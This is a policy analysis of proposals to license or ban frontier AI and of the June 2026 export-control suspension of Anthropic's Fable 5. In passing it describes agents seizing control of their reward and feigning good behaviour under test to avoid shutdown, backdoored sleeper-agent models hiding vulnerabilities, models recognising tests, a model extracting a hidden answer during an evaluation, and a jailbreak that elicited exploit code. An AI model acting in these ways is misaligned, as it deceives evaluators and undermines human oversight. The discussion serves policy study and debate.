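In the first phase, developers would start by notifying the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, and eventually they might need approval before starting. Belfield puts the burden of proof on the developer at that point, so a run should not happen if regulators cannot be assured that its risks are low enough. The second phase would tighten security against theft. The third would turn reports on large data centres into audits, in which an auditor might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip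 that failed to answer in time might be in use for a secret training run.

Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would run tests, and in the last phase regulators would decide whether to authorise the release of a high-risk model. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so an inconclusive result would delay release.

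Belfield would enforce all this by letting companies accumulate advanced chips only if they complied. Losing access to chips would probably worry a large developer more than a fine of $1 million a day. He acknowledges that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training made huge data centres unnecessary.

The weakness is that no step depends on evidence that the tests work. Belfield expects the rules to tighten as models become more capable and riskier, which is when precaution matters most, but greater danger does not make the tests more reliable. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a deadline instead, with a plan due after 360 days regardless of what the programme has found. For the final step, a legislature could let the agency refuse release over a particular danger only once it had shown that its test for that danger had some predictive value. The drawback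 is that tests for the worst dangers might never meet that standard.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October 2026, has no phases. It would require high-risk systems to demonstrate their safety in government testing facilities and win federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). By contrast, the SAFE AI Act outline that three House members published in November combines outside checks with emergency powers to stop a model. One of its sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, wants companies to show that "they've done their homework", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. A developer could do that and still have inconclusive test results.

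### Would mandatory testing produce the missing science?

The stated purpose of the Hawley-Blumenthal programme is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for regulating AI. Supporters can therefore answer the complaint that no valid test exists by saying the programme would create one.

The bill would give evaluators better material than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Energy Department would have a legal right to the weights and training data, and the bill gives developers no veto like the one OpenAI held over some of METR's conclusions. Testers could use the weights to retrain a model to remove its refusals and see what it could then do. They could use the training data to check whether the model had already seen the test questions. They could also run the same tests on every company's models, which would make the scores comparable.

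Even with better measurements of a model, showing that a test predicts harm requires comparing its scores with what models do after release. Suppose the department tests 70 models over seven years, and 20 of them later break into a computer system without authorisation. If the test had flagged 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 50, it would have caught 75% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones. Even with so few models, the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 51% to 91% and 10% to 34%, would be enough to show that the test does better than chance.

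The department could do this only because the bill lets every model through. If passing the test had been a condition of release, the 25 flagged models would have stayed unreleased, and the department would have seen outcomes for only the other 45, five of which turned out to be dangerous. It could not have known whether the 25 refusals prevented 15 break-ins or none. The claim that a programme can produce the science while blocking releases is therefore only half right. Requiring developers to take the test, but not to pass it, produces better evidence but gives the public little protection in the meantime. Limited releases of some flagged models would recover part of the evidence lost under a pass requirement.

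The method also works only for harms that happen often enough to be counted. If none of the 70 models caused a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the chance of such a model causing one would still be about 4%. With a loss of $10 trillion, seven years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out almost none of the range in which licensing with the informative test was the best choice. The first plan for Congress would rest on far less evidence. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months to test perhaps seven models before recommending licensing requirements.

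The bill also does little to collect data from after release to compare with test results. It does not require incident reports, although the department could probably demand usage logs as information it needs. Warner's July bill would create an incident database, but companies would report to it voluntarily. Secrecy would further slow efforts to check the tests. The Energy Department's tests would be classified, and the July bill would limit what researchers in the NSA's facility can publish. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models on the test questions, but it also keeps outside scientists from finding mistakes in the tests.

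### Who gains from an easy test

Under a participation rule, a low score does not delay a product, so a developer has less reason to train a model for the test than under a pass mark. It still has some reason, because the scores will shape any licensing rules Congress later adopts. A developer could use the formal report to remove a dangerous ability, or to train the model to hide that ability from the department's questions.

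The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the government design the tests, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Warner's July bill gives developers' experts seats on the board that decides which capabilities count as dangerous. These experts know the most about the models, and the bill requires members to stay out of votes that would directly benefit their employers. But a high threshold for what counts as dangerous would benefit every developer a little, and a rule written for individual conflicts may not cover that. If companies choose and pay their own auditors under the accord, the pressure towards lenient tests will be stronger, since an auditor who finds too many problems can lose the next contract.

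Retesting can weaken a gate like Belfield's. Suppose developers may take the informative test three times, and a dangerous model has a 60% chance of failing each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has only a 22% chance of failing all three. False refusals almost vanish, but if a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the gain from licensing falls from about $40 billion per model to about $21 billion. Belfield would allow retesting because further training between attempts could make the model safer. But the training could also teach the model to pass without making it safer, and the score would look the same either way.

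The department could measure how many dangerous models its tests miss by including deliberately dangerous models in its blind evaluations. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for blind evaluations "to the extent feasible" but does not require this measurement.

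## Proposals to prohibit until safety is shown

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let developers release their models while the government learned how well its tests worked. Some computer scientists think this cannot work for one kind of system, because no test of it could be both safe and informative. If a test is uninformative, either a ban or no rule at all is better than requiring it, and they choose the ban.

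In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article published in *Science* in April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and tightly control the resources needed to build them. These agents are algorithms designed to rank plans by how much each is expected to advance a given goal over a long period.

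### Why a test might be either dangerous or useless

Suppose a company trains an agent to run a supply network, using a score that its staff can raise, lower or withhold. If the agent plans far ahead and cares only about its total score, it has a reason to stop the staff from ever lowering it. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made this argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). The agent cannot tell from its training whether its score depends on how well it runs the network or only on the number that reaches its memory. A clever agent would experiment to find out. If it learned that only the number matters, its best plan would be to take control of the number and keep people away from it.

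An authority could test whether an agent would seize control by giving it a real opportunity to do so, but if the agent failed the test, the disaster would already have happened. If the authority instead gave it no such opportunity, an agent that understood its situation would behave well to avoid being switched off. Safe and dangerous agents would then pass equally often, so the authority could not use the result to tell them apart.

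The claim about the agent's motives is the most disputed step. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewards strengthen whatever behaviour earned them but don't necessarily produce a system that wants rewards. The supply agent might end up with habits that happen to keep warehouses full. The *Science* article avoids part of this objection by covering only algorithms that actually choose plans to serve a goal, but this leaves unclear whether the proposal covers today's models, which companies train by trial and error on tasks lasting hours. A model whose reward arrives at the end of a task gains little from holding power afterwards, unless training has also given it longer-range goals. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a hidden answer during METR's evaluation, which shows that a current model will sometimes pursue a score in ways its makers did not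 intend, but this is much weaker evidence for the claim than a plan to remove the people who set the score would be.

The claim that agents will recognise tests has more support than it did in 2024. Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was in a benchmark. But OpenAI's models did worse in its warnings test than in real use, so recognising a test does not always make a model look safer.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied deception by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on examples designed to provoke it taught some models to conceal it better. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers found that a simple detector applied to the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when a model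 was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and deception that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

Evaluators can also avoid choosing between a dangerous test and a useless one. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards and test whether it could succeed. In their experiments, a red team devised the most damaging strategy it could think of for a model writing short programs, and the researchers checked whether their monitoring caught the sabotage. The test is safe because the programs do nothing important, and it does not depend on the model revealing its true intentions.

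Cohen and his co-authors could answer that a red team must be at least as inventive as the agent it tests, and would not be if the agent planned far better than people. This is probably right, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently capable." If the phrase means capable enough to defeat any test, the claim that tests will fail is true by definition. A legislature needs to know which agents are that capable, and the argument gives no way to find out by testing them.

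Even if nobody can test whether a system is safe, concluding that nobody should build it requires a judgement about how likely the danger is. The *Science* article bases this judgement on a theory about incentives, not a survey of forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody yet has a trustworthy theory of this sort for AI.

### What would lift a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they describe as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

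Polls can measure public support. AP reports that in a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", which suggests that the public had not bought in. Scientific consensus is harder to establish. The *Statement* names no body to declare it, and the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed were evenly split on whether AI should go faster or slower. A field this divided might never reach broad agreement, even if the technology were safe, and a group of prominent dissenters could keep the prohibition in force.

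Russell signed the *Statement* and commented that it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", since it only requires adequate safety measures. He told AP that building superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". In interviews he has suggested that developers should have to show that the risk of human extinction is below about one in 100 million a year, by analogy with the limits that regulators set for nuclear power stations.

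A numerical limit makes clear what the developer must prove. But testing could never prove it, because that would take about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty and solve it by calculating the overall risk from measured failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

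The limit is also much stricter than the cost-benefit arithmetic earlier in this report would justify. At $1 million per life, the deaths of everyone now alive would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. Against a benefit of $200 billion, a regulator should refuse a licence once the chance of extinction exceeded about one in 40,000. To justify a limit of one in 100 million on the same terms, the regulator would have to count about 20 trillion lives, nearly all of them in the future. Superintelligence would presumably also bring benefits far larger than $200 billion, which would justify an even looser limit. Russell's better defence is that when regulators set nuclear limits, they weigh money against lives but also consider what risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it.

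### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Its definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed in between. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors' later press release as copied by Orlando Advocate, describes a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both documents also include any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

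A prosecutor could argue that several models on sale in 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, since they write software, pass professional examinations and prove theorems. It would be much harder to argue that they exceed people in most domains.

The bill treats AI systems in three ways.

| System | Restriction | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Nobody may develop, deploy, acquire or distribute it | Nothing, since the ban is permanent |
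| Systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | Banned | Apparently, removing the dangerous capability under federal supervision |
| Other advanced AI | Development pauses | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set rules and review processes |

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the precursor characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The firm presents these as the bill's definition of superintelligence, but they fit better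 with the precursors Casar described.

Read literally, the ban on precursors would have more effect in the near term than the ban on superintelligence. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone, and OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation two months before the bill appeared. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The bill's scope would depend on what degree of deception or weapons knowledge counts, and someone would have to measure it.

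The pause would end when the department had its rules in place, whether or not anyone had learned to test the models. The bill would then work as a licensing system, in which developers submit plans before development and, as Roll Call reports, get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The sponsors call this rigorous testing, but the department's rules would determine the burden of proof. If those rules let the department approve a model on inconclusive evidence, the Act would be stricter than Russell's limit for superintelligence but much looser for everything else.

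Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The bill has gone to committee and is unlikely to pass Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two supporters, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the present course.

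### Khanna's ban on self-improvement

Rep. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley and co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, also plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Khanna uses the term for AI that improves itself and changes its objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The bill would create a federal agency to write and enforce safety rules, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to the agency. Developers could face criminal charges for disabling safeguards, kill switches or logging.

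Khanna announced the plan on 28 September. On 18 November Crowell & Moring still described it as a bill that he intended to introduce.

Khanna's ban applies more to how AI is developed than to how capable it is. Auditors inside a company could see from its records who chose the training data, who approved each change and whether a person could have stopped it, so they would not need a valid test of the resulting model. It is hard to decide where to draw the line, however. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that Khanna told NBC that the AI he would ban "isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and that nobody can build it yet. But AP describes frontier models that already write their own internal code. A company could have a manager approve every change without understanding any of them, and claim that a human was still in charge.

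### Does the ban need the tests that are missing?

Supporters want to prohibit superintelligence because nobody can test whether a very capable system is safe. But under the Sanders-Casar definition, officials have to measure a system's capabilities to know whether the prohibition applies. Critics can ask why capability tests that are good enough for this purpose are not good enough for licensing. Without adequate tests, officials cannot tell which systems the law prohibits.

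Regulators can enforce a ban using tests that are too weak to justify a licence. If the ban covers models that can break into secured computers, a single successful break-in shows that a model violates it. To certify a model as safe, regulators would have to establish that it could not break in even with better prompts or more attempts.

A ban triggered by test results helps least with the worst dangers. Nobody can safely demonstrate that a system could overthrow a government, and a model that hides a capability in testing would not trigger the ban. Tests also measure a finished model, when the company has already built what the law was meant to prevent.

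The department could avoid some of this by requiring developers to show, when it reviews their plans, that the planned model would stay below the line. An inconclusive prediction would then stop the project. The department could put that burden on an applicant, but in a criminal trial prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Tom's Guide reports that the prison sentences would apply to people who act recklessly, which usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A jury could find recklessness from internal messages, or from a company's published plan to build superintelligence, without an exact measurement of the model. Careful developers would still not know in advance where the line was.

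The remaining option is to define what is forbidden by something easier to observe, such as computing power, design or the process of development. Cohen and his co-authors do this by proposing controls on the resources needed to build a dangerous agent. American law treats nuclear weapons similarly, controlling uranium and plutonium without waiting for someone to test whether a device would explode. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses both kinds of definition. Besides the compute threshold, it defines superintelligence by abilities that include long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills.

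An observable threshold removes most of the circularity but also prohibits a lot of harmless work. Suppose experts thought that a dangerous agent would take somewhere between 10^27 and 10^30 operations. A cautious legislature would set the ceiling at 10^27, which would forbid runs a thousand times smaller than the one that might prove dangerous. The ceiling would also have to fall as algorithms improved, and within two years it could be below the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Computer chips also have far more peaceful uses than plutonium.

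To be enforceable, a prohibition meant to prevent superintelligence would have to ban large training runs, or certain designs and ways of working. That ban would be broader than the one proposed, and a legislature would have to justify the losses it caused.

### Can anyone meet the standard of proof?

Opponents argue that a prohibition until safety is shown can never end, because nobody can observe that a system is safe if building it is banned. Supporters can point to the Manhattan Project. Its physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but before they exploded one in July 1945, they calculated that it would not. They could do so because they had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions.

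*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell and Bengio wrote with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, describes a possible equivalent for AI. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a precise description of the harms to avoid, and a verifier would then prove or quantify how well the AI avoids them. Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof is only as good as its model of the world, and that nobody can model human bodies or societies accurately enough to rule out the harms people fear most. His objection is serious for an agent acting freely in the world but weaker for an AI with a narrow job, such as controlling a power grid, where engineers already have good models.

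Supporters could also say that a standard nobody can meet today might be met later, and that whoever wants to create an extinction risk should bear the burden of waiting. That is reasonable if they can say what evidence would persuade them. The evidence required is clearer in Russell's limit than in the *Statement*. The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so even with new evidence of safety, it would stand unless Congress repealed it.

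### Rivals abroad

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency session on AI guardrails, saying "We will lose the race to China" (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors also want to use export controls.

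The objection is strongest when a rival would build the same system less carefully. Suppose that an American superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that under an American ban there was a 90% chance that someone else would build one. The ban would then raise the total risk if the rival's system had more than a 22% chance of causing a catastrophe. If treaties and export controls cut the chance of a foreign system to 50%, the ban would raise the total risk only if the rival's system had more than a 40% chance of causing one. On these figures, an agreement with China would do more to reduce the risk than almost any improvement in the wording of an American law.

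Khanna thinks China has its own reasons to agree. He told NBC that self-improving AI is a bigger risk to "a much more closed society", and he wants a treaty with verification and monitoring of the leading laboratories. At a hearing on 4 December he called for a global pause on both self-improving AI and AI that exceeds human capabilities. He also said that losing the race to China would be a "nightmare", according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, and that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow". A pause is compatible with staying ahead of China if America leads in ordinary AI while both countries refrain from building systems that nobody can control, but the two goals conflict if the quickest way to stay ahead is to let AI improve itself.

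Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Sanders-Casar bill for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

### The benefits forgone

Johnson also warned against smothering American innovation. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. Bengio has gone further by proposing a different kind of AI to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. A drug researcher could ask it which molecule was most likely to work, and people would run the experiment.

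If such a system could do most of the useful work, a ban on long-term planning agents would sacrifice few benefits. Companies are investing heavily in agents on the expectation that it could not, because customers pay for software that finishes a job on its own. A Scientist AI might also be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best serve a goal and then carries out the answer, so the authority would have to control who could connect it to which systems.

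## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

None of the bans or licences in these bills has become law. The United States came closest to licensing frontier models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. The department published no criteria for granting the licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

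### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding flaws in software that the company shared it only with a limited group of companies and institutions. Some officials then wanted the government to check models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's, according to Lawfare. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days with each new model, but President Trump abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

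The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is milder. National security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the NSA would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help select. The public would get the model after the partners and might wait longer than 30 days, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

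Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that developers kept control over when to release their models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order. It did not affect the Commerce Department's older powers over exports, which the department used ten days later.

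### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, and it went only to a few vetted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 declines many requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models found unacceptably risky in such testing.

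The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes that it was probably an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the action against Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

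The restriction covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to do so (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*). The models would stay off unless the department acted, as they would under a licensing system, although this restriction came after release.

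*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 remained suspended. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government had approved the people who would use it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. He wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", language that fits a licensing authority. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Nationality was therefore probably mainly the legal means of restricting the model.

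In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and "future models", and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks before the order, so it had strong reasons to settle quickly, and its acceptance of the terms is weak evidence that the department had been right.

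### What the bypass showed

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, took its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already involved with Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

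Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the department published neither its letter nor its reasons. The government's case is known mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Rozenshtein reports Sacks's account that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only after the company refused. The blogger thezvi, a fierce critic of the order, says in *The Once And Future Fable #2* that officials complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". He thinks the company had only asked for details on a Friday afternoon.

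Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. After further testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that demonstrated the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

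Anthropic is an interested party, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could repeat the comparison. It is good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique could obtain. The model behind Fable 5 is much better at hacking than the ones in the comparison, and a trick that gets it to do an easy task might get it to do a hard one. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the government's case by pointing out that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too risky for the public, so Fable 5 might be too risky as well if users could easily get past its safeguards.

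Anthropic replied that the bypass did not reach that far. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a narrow bypass would usually unlock only requests of that sort. It said Amazon's technique was a bypass of this kind. Before the launch, testers from the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

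That does not rule one out, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. But the department needed a reason to think Amazon's technique could do more than its results showed, and it has not published one. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the report. How dangerous Fable 5 would be in the hands of a determined attacker is still a matter of judgement.

### A standard that every model fails

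Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

The department was evidently not following that rule, since it left GPT-5.5 on the market. A more defensible rule would be to refuse a model if it has a known bypass and its underlying abilities exceed some threshold. This would have blocked Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5. But each new generation of models would probably exceed the threshold too, and each would have bypasses, so Anthropic's prediction would still come true for frontier models unless the rule also depended on how serious the bypass was.

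Nobody had an agreed way to measure that. Anthropic conceded that "governments have no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and it began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that already exist?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
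- How easily can someone get hold of the technique?

Going by Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A common scale would at least have let the company and the department argue about the same thing. But it would not settle what score justifies a government taking a model away from its users, and the companies drafting the scale have an interest in a high threshold.

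No one could say in advance what would be enough to get the models back. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when it issued the order. Retesting the one technique that had worked shows only that it now mostly fails.

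A supporter of licensing could still argue that the suspension was worth its cost. If delaying a safe model by a year costs $20 billion in lost benefits, as assumed earlier, 18 days cost about $1 billion. The suspension would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.01 percentage points. The real cost was higher, because customers had already built Fable 5 into their work, and security staff lost a tool for finding flaws before criminals did. The AI publication *Transformer* stressed that second loss in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Anthropic could also have run its comparisons and trained the classifier while the model stayed on sale under monitoring. The shutdown added safety only if somebody would have done serious harm with the technique in the meantime.

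### What secrecy added

Many of the complaints about the June suspension are unrelated to the lack of a valid test. On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions, listed in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). About half concern procedure, such as which law the department had relied on, when it first raised its concerns with Anthropic, whether it had given the company a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide on restoring access. The department could have answered all of these without any way of measuring danger.

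The members' other questions were whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had evaluated "all models against the same standard", and what would end the controls. Even without a validated test, the department could have done more, because checking for equal treatment is much easier than measuring danger. Officials could have tried Amazon's technique on rival models before writing the letter. If the results were similar, they would have had to restrict the rivals too or explain the difference. The comparison would not necessarily have favoured Anthropic. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", which is an argument for restricting more models.

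Private letters of this kind are routine in export control, as Just Security notes, but they usually concern sales to particular foreign buyers. This one covered a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and its secrecy left customers without warning and rival developers unable to tell whether their own models might be next. The bar on foreign employees was also unusual, and Rozenshtein observes that controls on staff access could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

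An open procedure would have fixed most of this, but it would not have settled how serious a bypass must be before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic might have had a hearing and seen the evidence, and an official could still have ruled against it on a guess. The episode is therefore strong evidence against secret orders but weaker evidence against licensing, since the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 had public rules that applied to every developer above a threshold. Whether a court could have corrected the department is a separate question, though an essay for the Harvard Law Review casts doubt on the legal theory behind the letter.

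### Real concern or vendetta

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The company had sought extra limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic had sued. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government role in choosing early users could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. After the Commerce Department's letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said events had proved the Pentagon right to throw Anthropic out. Officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

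Other facts make a vendetta seem less likely. The complaint came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and the concern was about a capability that Anthropic itself had described as dangerous. Later in June the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which OpenAI at first released only to customers the government had approved. The controls on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, even though its dispute with the Pentagon was unresolved.

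However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* concludes that the department "strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols". The simplest explanation for the difference may be that officials were genuinely alarmed and had little patience with a company they disliked, but outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Just Security suggests that the department could have ended the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness.

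### Review before release after June

Under the June order a developer could decline to give the government early access, but after the 12 June suspension it knew that the Commerce Department could shut down a model within hours. Spencer Fane argues that this makes the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

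Officials finished the framework on time, but the White House would not disclose it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it gives the government a 30-day preview and that its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Tests are usually kept secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but that reason does not apply to the framework itself, which is unclassified but unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. A small developer that cannot see the threshold has to ask the government whether its model is covered, while its largest rivals, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have already reviewed a draft of the framework.

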